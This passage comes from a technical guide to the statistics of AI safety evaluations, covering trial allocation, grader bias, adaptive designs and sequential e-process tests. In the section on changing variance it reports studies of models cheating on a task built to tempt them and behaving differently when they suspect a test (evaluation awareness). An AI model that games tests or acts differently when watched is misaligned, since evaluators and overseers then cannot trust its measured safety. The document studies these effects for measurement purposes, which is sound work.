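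*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated tests with the models set to always choose the most likely word, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed. The changes almost cancelled out in the average. They came from the computing hardware, where the mix of requests processed together can alter rounding and change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely.

Scores can also vary much more. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares models' safety on a scale from 0 to 100. A safe model's score on one run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points. The average of nine runs was within 0.9 points, but the ten-run average included those same nine runs, so the two could hardly have differed much.

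Repeating each prompt many times makes sense when the aim is to measure the risk on each prompt separately. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 samples. With that many samples per prompt, 1,800 trials would cover 36 to 90 prompts.

### Grader noise and grader bias

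A grader can err at random or in a consistent direction. If a grader's errors average to zero, they only add a third variance, σ_g², which the evaluator can reduce by grading each response several times. The formula for repeats, applied to gradings, gives the best number per response as √(c_t × σ_g² / (c_g × σ_w²)), where c_g is the cost of one grading. If an agent task costs 20 times as much as grading it, and σ_g² is a fifth of σ_w², each response should get two gradings.

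Larsen measured this noise using prompts to which a model had given exactly the same response all five times. The grader, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave these identical responses mixed labels on 1 of 643 prompts for Llama, but on 9 of 154 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A grader that labels one model's answers consistently may not do so for another's.

Consistent errors are a much bigger problem. If a grader misses a fifth of the harm in responses to the harmful compliance check, a model with a true mean of 0.30 appears to have a mean of 0.24, just below the check's threshold of 0.25. With 512 trials, power is about 1% instead of 88%, and each additional trial lowers it further because the average converges on the wrong value.

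Consistent differences of this kind occur in practice. Larsen's two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,000 responses from two models. Llama labelled 5.6% of them as full compliance and Haiku labelled 8.3%. The difference of 2.7 points is larger than the design gap of the data leakage check. At least one grader must be wrong by the evaluator's standard, and the evaluator can find out which only by using responses with trustworthy labels.

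Messing estimated how much such differences contribute to the uncertainty of a safety score, using 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Three language models graded each response. Differences in the graders' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and variation between repeated gradings under the same settings added less than 0.5%. Using three graders with three versions of the grading instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more versions and repeating each grading eight times raised the cost to 120 times the original but cut the error by only another 5%.

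Three graders give only a rough estimate of how much graders differ. Averaging their scores also reduces only the errors they don't share. If all three overlook the same kind of coded threat, averaging won't correct the error.

### Dividing the work among graders

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of grader as an allocation problem. An evaluator wants an accurate score for every response in a set and has several graders with known prices but unknown noise. An earlier paper, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), solved the version with a single grader.

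If the grading variances were known, the best plan would send each response only to the grader with the lowest product of cost and variance. For example, a human who charges 20 with a variance of 0.01 has a product of 0.20, while a language model that costs 1 with a variance of 0.05 has a product of 0.05. Twenty gradings by the language model cost the same as one by the human, and their average has a quarter of the variance. Each response's share of the budget should be proportional to its lowest product if the goal is to minimize the largest error, or to the square root of that product, as in Neyman allocation, if the goal is to minimize the total squared error.

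When the noise is unknown, their method has two phases:

1. Send every response to every grader a fixed number of times, and estimate each standard deviation.
2. Add a safety margin to every estimate.
3. Divide the remaining budget as if the raised estimates were true, and compute the final scores from the new gradings alone.

The margin serves the same purpose as the inflation factor, but it is added instead of multiplied. An added margin protects the evaluator even when a pilot variance is zero, which an inflation factor cannot do. As the budget grows, the method's error approaches that of an evaluator who knew the noise levels from the start.

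This guarantee is useful only when the budget is very large. With 100 responses, three graders, scores between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.03 if each grader grades each response 20 times. That is about twice the largest possible standard deviation. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require each grader to grade each response about 2,000 times. In the experiments, a version of the method without the margin did as well or better. Both versions beat an even division of the budget on real gradings of chatbot answers.

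The method also assumes that all the graders are right on average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if each grader has its own lasting bias, no amount of grading can recover the true score without further information. Their test on real data kept only responses for which the three graders' most common scores agreed. This removed much of the bias in advance, but the errors still levelled off above zero. Repeated gradings at temperature 0 may be identical, in which case they cannot be used to estimate the noise.

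*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how to correct a cheap grader's bias using a trusted but expensive grader. The cheap grader scores every response, and the expensive grader also scores a random share, s. The estimate is the cheap grader's average score plus a correction based on the differences between the two graders' scores on the responses both graded. On average, this estimate equals the average score the expensive grader would have given across all responses, however biased the cheap grader is.

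The best share depends on the graders' prices and on D, the average squared difference between their scores. If V is the variance of the expensive grader's scores, then

**best s = √[(cheap price / expensive price) × D / (V − D)]**

Suppose a human grader costs 20 times as much per response as a language model, V is 0.16 and D is 0.04. The human should then score 13% of the responses. Grading then takes about 48% of the budget that human grading alone would need for the same precision. If D is nearly as large as V, the language model doesn't help and the human should score everything.

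These savings leave out the cost of producing the responses, which can be the largest cost in an agent check. If each trial also costs 20, the formula must add that to the cheap grader's price, because every additional response incurs it. The best share then rises to 59% and the saving shrinks to 4%. Cheap graders therefore help most where responses cost little and human time is scarce.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested a version that sends the expensive grader the responses on which the cheap one is least certain. When the settings came from comparisons of other models, this version needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often people would prefer one chatbot to another. Without such data, they had the expensive grader score the first 200 responses, and the gains were smaller. The expensive grader in that test was itself a language model, and the method can't remove the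 expensive grader's bias.

### When checks share prompts, a grader or a model version

Most of the earlier formulas treat the errors on different checks as independent. Claims about several checks at once need this assumption, but the power-optimal split doesn't, because each check's miss probability depends only on its own scores. With four checks at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% if the errors are independent, but could be anywhere from 5% to 20% if they are related. The Bonferroni correction still works in that case. Under the reversed null hypothesis, the 60% chance that a safe model passes all four checks could be as low as 52% or as high as 88%. The confidence limits used for the ratio rule would all hold in at least 60% of pilots, instead of 66%.

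A shared grader does more damage, because its bias affects every check and doesn't shrink as the number of trials grows. Suppose some graders are stricter than others, so that their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, and the evaluator picks one at random. The variance of each average becomes σ²/n + 0.005², and the trials needed are no longer proportional to the difficulty index. If the cut-offs allow for this, power under the power-optimal split falls from 88% to 75% on data leakage, where the design gap is only 0.02, but stays above 87% on unsafe agent actions. Moving trials can't solve the problem, since giving data leakage all 1,800 would raise its power only to 90%. Averaging the scores of three independent graders would raise it from 75% to 83% with no extra trials.

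If the same responses could be graded for both harmful compliance and dishonesty, the two checks together would need only as many trials as the harder one. The total difficulty would fall from 225 to 189, and the lowest power would rise from 88% to 93%. The formula that makes the trials on all checks add up to the budget would no longer apply. However, an unlucky choice of prompts would distort both results, and prompts written to invite crime may give a model few opportunities to lie.

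If the model stays the same and the checks use separate prompts and graders, the errors on different checks are independent. A model that leaks data may also be more likely to deceive users, but that is a relationship between its true means, not between the errors. The independence fails if the developer updates the model or its safety filters partway through the test. Every check then mixes two systems, and the pilot variances may describe the one that users will never see. Repeated trials can also fail to add information if the developer's server returns a saved answer to a repeated prompt. The evaluator should ask the developer to freeze the version and turn off the reuse of saved answers before the pilot begins.

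## Revising the split as results arrive

An evaluator can run the main phase in batches instead of dividing all of it based on one pilot. After each batch, they re-estimate every variance and give the next batch to the checks that are furthest behind their shares. In the distorted pilot used earlier, ten trials put the leakage index at 37 instead of 100, and the plug-in split left that check with 65% power. The best one-off correction raised this to only 74%. If the evaluator instead commits only the next 400 trials based on the bad estimate, leakage gets about 91 of them, which brings its estimated index to about 94 on average. The remaining 1,360 trials can then raise the check's power to 87%.

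Early mistakes in the split do little harm because power depends on how many trials a check has had by the end, not on when they ran. But the evaluator can't take trials back, so any trials a check has already run beyond its final share are lost to the other checks.

### How a low estimate keeps itself low

When a test's variance estimate is too high, the test gets extra trials, and the new scores soon correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low reduces the test's trials, and if it is low enough, the scores needed to correct it are never collected. *Logarithmic Neyman Regret for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect* (Neopane, Ramdas and Singh, 2024) gives an example with two participants. The first receives the treatment and has an outcome of 0, and the second is in the control group and has an outcome of 1. The plug-in rule then gives the treatment group a share of zero,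 and the share stays at zero because nobody else receives the treatment.

The leakage check could get stuck in the same way if every pilot trial scores 0. Suppose 90% of responses leak nothing and score 0, while the other 10% score about 0.67, which gives the σ of 0.20 in the example. A ten-trial pilot would then have a 35% chance of scoring 0 on every trial.

A *minimum share* for every check prevents this. With a minimum of 5%, leakage gets 20 of the next 400 trials even when its estimated index is zero. The chance that those 20 trials also show no leak is 12%, and the chance that there is still no leak after another batch of 400 is 1.5%. The minimum should be high at first, when the estimates are poor, and fall as they improve, because a high minimum at the end wastes trials on easy checks.

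### Adaptive Neyman allocation

Statisticians have studied how fast the minimum should fall, mostly for experiments with a treatment group and a control group. Participants arrive one at a time, and the experimenter chooses each one's probability P of receiving the treatment. The final estimate divides each participant's outcome by the probability of being assigned to the group they ended up in, which keeps the estimate right on average even if P changes during the experiment.

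If a participant's outcome would be y₁ under treatment and y₀ under control, that participant adds y₁²/P + y₀²/(1 − P) to a running total that determines the variance. *Neyman regret* is this total over all T participants minus the total under the best single value of P, chosen with hindsight. The percentage by which the variance exceeds the ideal is roughly proportional to regret divided by T. Quadrupling the number of participants therefore halves that percentage if regret grows as √T, and cuts it by nearly three quarters if regret grows as log T.

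Dai, Gradu and Harshaw (2023), in *CLIP-OGD*, were the first to prove that an adaptive design approaches the ideal variance at a known rate. OGD stands for online gradient descent, which means moving P a small step in whichever direction the latest outcome suggests. The design starts at P = ½ and applies this update after each participant:

**new P = old P − η × G, kept between δ and 1 − δ**

G is −Y²/P³ if the participant received the treatment and Y²/(1 − P)³ if not, where Y is the outcome. A large outcome in the treatment group therefore raises P. The step size η is 1/√T. The minimum share δ for participant number t is ½ × t^(−1/α), where α = √(5 ln T). Keeping P between δ and 1 − δ is called *clipping*. In an experiment with 1,800 participants, if the first participant receives the treatment and has an outcome of 1, the update would raise P from 0.50 to 0.69, but clipping limits it to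 0.55.

Neopane and colleagues' method, clipped second-moment tracking, does not use a gradient. It recalculates the plug-in share after every participant, measuring each group's noise by the average squared outcome, and clips the share at a minimum of ½ × t^(−1/3). The exponent is a compromise. If the minimum falls too slowly, the method is slow to reach an ideal share that is far from even, and if it falls too fast, a neglected group produces too few outcomes to correct a bad estimate. They also show that a minimum that shrinks exponentially, as in an earlier method, can leave the design permanently away from the ideal share. Once clipping no longer affects the share, the error in P shrinks as 1/√t. The loss per participant is proportional to the square of that error, so it shrinks as 1/t, and the total loss over T participants grows as log T.

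*Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* (Noarov, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses Clip-OGD's update with a step size proportional to 1/t. Regret then grows at close to log T, and the experimenter no longer has to fix T in advance. The paper also gives a version that keeps regret low within several overlapping groups of participants at once, but its regret grows faster, at the √T rate.

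| Method | Growth of Neyman regret | Main assumption about outcomes | Minimum share after 10, 100 and 1,800 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-OGD (2023) | About √T | Any order, with average size within fixed bounds | 34%, 24%, 15% |
| Clipped second-moment tracking (2024) | About log T | Independent draws between 0 and 1 from an unchanging distribution | 23%, 11%, 4% |
| Modified Clip-OGD (2025) | Slightly above log T | Any order, but no participant has both outcomes near zero | 28%, 23%, 19% |

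The last column uses the settings from each paper's own simulations, with T = 1,800 for Clip-OGD.

These rates describe long experiments. In simulations using data from an insurance experiment with Egyptian microfinance clients, Clip-OGD needed about 4,000 participants just to match an even split. Noarov and colleagues' version settled quickly when outcomes varied little, but with the noisiest outcomes its regret was still high after about 50,000 participants. Clipped second-moment tracking did better than Clip-OGD in nine simulated settings with 1,000 to 20,000 participants.

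Clipped second-moment tracking also beat a pilot followed by a fixed split. This is weaker evidence against pilots than it seems, because the pilot had only T^(1/3) participants, or 10 out of 1,000. Dai and colleagues used the same rule, which gives 24 out of the 14,445 participants in their full data set. Yamin's n^(2/3) rule would give about 590.

### What carries over to safety checks

All three methods are designed to precisely estimate the difference between two averages. An evaluator who extended one of them to the four checks and ran it perfectly would get roughly the Neyman split, which gives the leakage check 50% power. The log T rate wouldn't apply, because it relies on a loss that shrinks with the square of the error in the share, and the weakest check's loss doesn't shrink that way. The stricter assumption behind the 2025 result also fails on most safety checks, where a typical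 trial scores 0.

The falling minimum does carry over. For two groups, ½ × t^(−1/3) starts at an even split, so the natural counterpart for four checks is ¼ × t^(−1/3), which gives 3.4% after 400 trials. Nobody has tested this version. A safe minimum also falls slowly. In the two-group schedule, it reaches 5% only at the 1,000th participant and 2% at about the 15,600th.

### Choosing the next prompt

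Some work adapts the testing of AI models directly, but within one list of prompts instead of across checks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026) presents a method that chooses each run to estimate on how many prompts a model's probability of behaving well is above some threshold, such as 95%.

1. Describe what is known about each prompt's pass rate by a Beta distribution, the standard Bayesian choice for an unknown probability. If it starts as Beta(α, β), then after r passes in n runs it is Beta(α + r, β + n − r).
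2. Compute F, the probability that the pass rate is at or below the threshold. The prompt contributes F(1 − F) to the variance of the count.
3. Work out how much one more run on each prompt would reduce that contribution on average.
4. Run the prompt with the largest expected reduction, update its distribution, and repeat.

Suppose the threshold is 90% and every pass rate was equally likely at the start. A prompt that has passed 5 runs out of 10 contributes only 0.0003, because its pass rate is almost certainly below 90%. A prompt that has passed all 10 contributes 0.22, because there is still a 31% chance that its pass rate is below 90%. The next run therefore goes to the second prompt.

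The method needed 43–44% fewer runs than cycling through the prompts in order on two agent benchmarks, one with 15 household tasks in a simulated world and one with 27 web-research questions. It needed fewer than half as many runs in a comparison of two chatbots on 80 prompts. It had no clear advantage at a threshold of 95% on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, because the model (OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini) refused nearly all of them nearly every time.

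This is because, with the same starting assumption, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%. Almost every prompt therefore stays uncertain for a long time, and the adaptive method gains little by choosing among them. For a threshold of 80%, 13 refusals in a row are enough, so the reliable prompts drop out early and the remaining runs go to the few doubtful ones. Kher and colleagues report savings of 54% to 84% on the same benchmark at thresholds of 80% or lower.

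An evaluator can't use this rule unchanged to check the mean harm score. The prompt with 5 passes in 10 needs no more runs for the count, but it is the noisiest kind of prompt for an average. The savings also apply only to a fixed list of prompts.

### When revising is worth the trouble

Adaptation saves trials when some checks or prompts settle early, others don't, and a small part of the budget can show which is which. JailbreakBench at 95% fails the first condition because almost no prompt settles early. The four-check example meets all three, but a large first batch provides most of the benefit. After 100 trials on every check, even a leakage estimate at its 5th percentile lowers that check's power by only about four points, so later revisions can add little. With 50 checks and the same 1,800 trials, a first batch of 100 each would exceed the budget, and the case for revising in small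 steps is much stronger.

Waiting for results also takes time. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, lists the drawbacks of adaptive testing. Trials have to run in sequence instead of all at once, models are harder to compare because each gets a different series of tests, and nobody can reproduce the result without a complete log. An outside tester with a few days of access may have time for two or three batches, which is enough for only four checks.

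### When the variance itself moves

Besides being estimated with noise, the variance can change between the pilot and the main phase, and more pilot data doesn't help with that. Suppose a pilot measures the leakage variance perfectly at 0.04, but the variance is 0.09 in the main phase. The true index is then 225 instead of 100. A split based on the pilot gives the leakage check 800 trials and 60% power, while the best split would give every check 73% power. Inflation factors and confidence limits don't account for the change in variance either, because they allow only for sampling error.

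Dai and colleagues simulated a mild case by swapping the treatment and control outcomes of the first 100 participants. The pilot-based design then did worse than an even split, even in large experiments, while Clip-OGD was hardly affected. Clip-OGD's guarantee holds for outcomes in any order, but only relative to the best fixed share, so it doesn't ensure that the design will follow a best share that keeps changing.

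The most obvious cause of a change in variance is a new model version. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes one task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, but their variances were similar (0.245 and 0.224) because p(1 − p) is nearly flat when p is around 50%. The tester then added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 still cheated in 53% of runs, but Fable 5.2's rate fell to 7%, which cut its variance to 0.065. That edit would leave Fable 5.1's difficulty index almost unchanged and divide Fable 5.2's by 3.4.

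Data from earlier models are a risky substitute for a pilot. Ling and colleagues report that when a new model differs greatly from its predecessors, methods that choose test items from past results can lose their advantage over random sampling.

**A larger compute allowance** changes the variance too. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent could use on each task. About 8% of a set of hacking tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. On one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million. A pilot with a smaller allowance would record no successes on that task and a variance of zero, however many trials it had. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and AISI had already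 found that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual allowance. But scores on a medical benchmark levelled off within the usual limits. An evaluator should run the pilot with the allowance planned for the main phase. If the allowance has to rise later, the evaluator should recalculate the split using the new variance and the higher cost per trial.

Testers who learn have a similar effect. If a team's attacks succeed 5% of the time in the first week and 30% in the third, the variance more than quadruples, from 0.048 to 0.21. The evaluator can keep the original attacks as one check, so that its results stay comparable over time, and count the new ones as a separate check.

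A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to control, because the evaluator may not know what triggered it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

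The direction of the effect isn't obvious. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Naming the correct objective shifted results in one direction, and naming an incorrect one shifted them in the other. This fits the Fable 5.2 result, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark. Rewording the instructions after the pilot is therefore risky if the new wording reveals more of the evaluation's purpose. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that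 make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Anchor prompts

Comparing one ordinary batch with the next detects such changes poorly because the batches contain different prompts. *Anchor prompts* are a fixed set that the evaluator reruns in every batch with the same settings, so differences between prompts cancel out of the comparison. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that the median share of variance between prompts was about three quarters on coding problems. If the share is three quarters, the change in an anchor average has half the standard error of the change between two equally large sets of new prompts.

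Anchor scores can shift because the grader has changed rather than the model. To check, the evaluator can save the anchor responses from the first batch and grade them again later. If the scores differ, the grader has changed. The evaluator should also mix the anchors with other prompts, since a developer who could recognise them might fix the model's behaviour only on those.

### A batch procedure for the four checks

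With 1,800 trials, the evaluator could use the following procedure. It combines the ideas above in a new way, and nobody has tested it on real checks.

1. Fix the model version, instructions, grader and allowance per trial, and choose 15 anchor prompts for each check.
2. Run 100 trials on each check, all on different prompts and including the anchors. This uses 400 trials.
3. Run the 60 anchors again. If they show no change, estimate the four indices and work out how many of the first 1,010 scored trials each check should have. Divide the next 610 trials to reach those totals, but give every check at least 30, a minimum share of about 5%.
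4. Run the anchors again, re-estimate the indices from all the valid scores, and divide the last 610 trials so that the totals match each check's share of 1,620.
5. Run the anchors once more, to catch a change during the last batch.

The 180 repeated anchor runs take 10% of the budget and don't count towards the scores. The table shows what happens if the first leakage estimate is at its 5th percentile, the other estimates are exact and nothing drifts.

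| Check | First batch | Estimated index | Second batch | Revised index | Third batch | Total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 100 | 78 | 285 | 94 | 310 | 695 | 84% |
| Harmful compliance | 100 | 64 | 216 | 64 | 158 | 474 | 86% |
| Dishonesty | 100 | 36 | 79 | 36 | 87 | 266 | 86% |
| Unsafe agent actions | 100 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 185 | 86% |

A one-off pilot of 100 trials per check, with no anchors and no second revision, would also have given the leakage check 84% power. The anchors reduce power by about as much as the second revision increases it, so the procedure is worth using only when something might change during testing. The power figures also depend on using a final test that stays valid when earlier scores influence the number of trials.

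The evaluator needs to decide in advance when to discard old results. If the developer reports a new version, or the evaluator has to change the instructions, grader or allowance, the evaluator should immediately drop all earlier scores from both the variance estimates and the result, because an average over two versions describes neither of them. If nobody has reported a change but a check's anchor average moves by more than three standard errors, the evaluator should regrade the old responses and rerun the anchors, then discard the earlier scores if the shift persists. With four checks and three comparisons each, the three-standard-error threshold raises a false alert in about 3% of evaluations.

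With fifteen anchors, the rule can detect only large changes. If three quarters of the variance is between prompts, it has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.14 in the mean leakage score, or of 0.32 in the agent score. Detecting a shift of 0.02, the leakage check's design gap, would take about 740 anchors, which is more trials than the whole check receives. A frozen version and a written record of every change therefore protect better than any number of anchors the budget allows.

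Discarding results reduces power, but keeping an outdated split can reduce it more. Suppose only the leakage check changes after the first batch, and its variance rises from 0.04 to 0.09. An evaluator who notices this, discards 100 trials and revises the split gets 67% power on every check. Keeping the original split leaves 700 usable leakage trials and 55% power on that check. If the developer replaces the whole model at that point, all 400 trials are lost, and power falls to about 75% on every check even if no index has changed. The access agreement should therefore require the developer to replace any trials that a version change makes useless.

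## Stopping early without losing control of false alarms

The tests used so far keep their 5% false-alarm rate only if a check's own scores don't influence when testing ends. An evaluator who runs a check in batches may want to stop as soon as the results look bad, but doing so would break this condition.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

An ordinary test computes a *p-value*, the probability that a model exactly on the threshold would produce results at least as bad as those observed, and flags the model if this is below 5%. Suppose an evaluator tests such a model after 400 trials and, if it isn't flagged, tests it again after 800. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of a false alarm at either point is about 8%. With five equally spaced tests, it is about 13%.

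Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, describe the same mistake in a drug trial where researchers find no effect in 100 participants and try again with 200. Each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who checks the p-value after every observation, with no limit, is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that an ordinary confidence interval may also miss the true value too often if the data determine when sampling ends.

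### Evidence that an evaluator can check after every trial

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. It starts at 1 and can't fall below zero, and if the null is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares it to a gambler's winnings from betting against the null. Such bets make no profit on average if the null is true, so a gambler who wins a lot has grounds to doubt it.

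Take the earlier pass-or-fail check, which allows a failure rate of 1% and should catch a model that fails 3% of the time. After each trial, the evaluator multiplies the evidence by the probability of that outcome at 3%, divided by its probability at 1%:

- A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.03/0.01 = 3.
- A pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

For a model that fails exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, because the many small losses cancel the few large gains. If the model fails 3% of the time, the gains outweigh the losses and the evidence tends to grow.

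The evaluator flags the model when the evidence reaches 20. That number comes from *Ville's inequality*, which applies to every e-process:

**if the null is true, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α**

With α = 5%, 1/α is 20. The word "ever" means that the limit covers all looks at the data together, however many there are.

Four failures multiply the evidence by 3⁴ = 81. After 68 passes the evidence is still about 20.2, and a 69th pass brings it below 20, so four failures within the first 72 trials are enough for a flag. Each further failure allows about 54 more passes.

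| Failures so far | Latest trial at which this many failures triggers a flag |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 72 |
| 5 | 127 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 8 | 291 |
| 10 | 401 |

### What the freedom to stop costs

The fixed-size version of this check runs up to 390 trials and flags the model at the eighth failure. The e-process needs ten failures by trial 390, but it can flag a bad model much sooner. The next table compares the two using exact or nearly exact calculations, with a limit of 390 trials for both.

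| True failure rate | Fixed-size test: chance of a flag | Average trials | E-process: chance of a flag | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | nearly 390 | 2.8% | nearly 390 |
| 3% | 90% | 260 | 81% | 211 |
| 10% | almost 100% | 80 | almost 100% | 38 |

At the design gap, the e-process loses nine percentage points of power. Restoring power to 90% would require raising the limit from 390 trials to about 545. Part of the loss arises because Ville's inequality bounds the false-alarm rate for a test that never ends. This test stops at 390 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is only 2.8%. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses e-processes to estimate language models' scores, describes a similar drawback of intervals that remain valid at every look. They narrow more slowly than ordinary intervals, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of trials.

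An evaluator who knows the number of trials in advance and has no use for early results should prefer the fixed-size test. The e-process is worth using when some models may be much worse than the design gap assumes, or when the evaluator can use the saved trials elsewhere.

### A wrong variance costs power, not validity

The same idea works for graded scores. For a score Y between 0 and 1 and a threshold θ, the evaluator multiplies the evidence after each trial by

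**1 + λ(Y − θ)**

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the trial and between 0 and 1/θ. (The pass-or-fail example is the case λ ≈ 2.02.) If the model's mean is at or below θ, then Y − θ is zero or negative on average, and the expected multiplier is at most 1. The standard deviation appears nowhere in this argument, and neither does the normal distribution. An evaluator whose pilot badly misjudged σ therefore still has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

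The best bet size, λ, depends on the variance. For a model that exceeds the threshold by the design gap Δ, it is roughly Δ/(σ² + Δ²). With that bet, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 1/(2a) per trial, where a is the difficulty index. The evidence then takes about 6a trials on average to reach 20, or about 380 for harmful compliance. Because this number is proportional to the same index that determined the power-optimal split, harder checks still need more trials.

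A bad variance estimate can prevent this growth. If the pilot puts the variance at 37% of its true value, as in the distorted pilots used earlier, the bet is about 2.7 times the ideal size. The evidence then tends to shrink even when the model is unsafe, just as a gambler with an edge can go broke by betting too much. Betting too little is far less harmful, since half the ideal bet keeps about three quarters of the growth. The evaluator should therefore start with small bets and adjust them as scores arrive, which is valid as long as each bet depends only on earlier trials.

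Many standard rules for adjusting bets protect against data chosen by an adversary, which is more caution than independent trials need. Xu and colleagues instead estimate how well the current strategy would do on the next observation by leaving out past observations one at a time. Their tests of whether two sets of data differ had more power than tests with earlier betting rules.

### The conditions that remain

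*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) gives the conditions for a valid betting test. The evaluator must choose each bet using only earlier results, and under the null the bet must not be profitable on average, given everything seen so far. For the 1% check, this means an acceptable model's chance of failing the next trial must be at most 1%, whatever happened in earlier trials.

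Repeated trials on one prompt can break this condition. Suppose 2% of prompts make a model fail half the time and the rest never do, so its overall failure rate is an acceptable 1%. After one failure, the next run on the same prompt has a 50% chance of failing. If the evaluator runs each prompt ten times in a row and updates the evidence after every run, the chance of a false alarm over a long test exceeds 20%. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging the ten runs into a single score, which is a valid input to the betting formula.

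Choosing prompts in response to earlier failures creates the same problem. An evaluator who moves towards topics where the model has failed will see a failure rate above the population rate, even if the model's overall rate is acceptable. Grader errors can also cause false alarms, because the guarantee covers only the rate of *graded* failures. If a grader marks 1% of harmless responses as failures, a perfectly safe model is exactly at the threshold, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is over it.

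### Searching for one bad check among several

An e-process also lets the evaluator decide, trial by trial, which check to run next. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, study this for a *global null*, the hypothesis that every data source is acceptable. Here, the sources would be the four checks. A single e-process combines evidence from all the sources, and they prove that its false-alarm guarantee holds however the evaluator uses past results to choose the next source.

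They then ask which choice makes the evidence grow fastest. Their method, called SPRUCE, works as follows.

1. Run one trial on every source.
2. For each source, calculate how fast the evidence would have grown under the best fixed bet in hindsight.
3. Add an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for sources with few trials.
4. Run the next trial on the source with the highest total, and repeat.

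In the long run, the evidence grows as fast as it would if the tester knew from the start which source was best and how much to bet on it. The expected time to a rejection also matches what it would be with that knowledge as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero. In a simulated trial of several versions of a treatment, with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, SPRUCE needed on average about 44% as many observations as sampling the versions in turn.

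SPRUCE maximises the chance of finding at least one problem, as does the clinical design that puts every patient into one test. This is a different goal from giving every check adequate power. Suppose a model exceeds the thresholds for both data leakage and unsafe agent actions by their design gaps. Evidence from the agent check grows four times as fast, so the ideal strategy would run only that check, and the evidence would reach 20 after about 150 trials. The evaluator would know that something is wrong but would have learned almost nothing about leakage. SPRUCE does run inferior sources, but the number of trials it gives each one grows only with the logarithm of the total.

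The theory also describes much longer tests than this one. After 450 trials on a check, SPRUCE's allowance for uncertainty would be more than 0.5 with an ordinary exploration setting, while the fastest of the four growth rates is about 0.02. The allowance would be much larger than any real difference between the checks, so SPRUCE would divide 1,800 trials almost evenly among them. An evaluator could lower the exploration setting, but the simulations don't show how that would work on checks this hard to distinguish.

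### Flagging several checks at once

To say which checks a model fails, the evaluator needs a separate e-process for each one. With four checks, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for flagging a failure from 20 to 80, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) offers a less strict alternative called e-BH, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. The evaluator ranks the checks by evidence and flags the top j checks, where j is the largest number for which all of them have evidence of at least 4/(0.05 × j). One flag requires evidence of 80, two require 40 each, and four require 20 each. The limit holds however the checks' errors are related, which is useful when they share a grader. However, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that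 e-BH's actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, which reduces its power.

More testing can also cancel a flag. Suppose the evidence stands at 45 for leakage and 42 for dishonesty, so e-BH flags both. The evaluator runs a few more dishonesty trials, and the evidence for dishonesty drops to 35. e-BH then flags neither, although the evidence for leakage hasn't changed. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) argue in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* that collecting more data should never cancel a flag.

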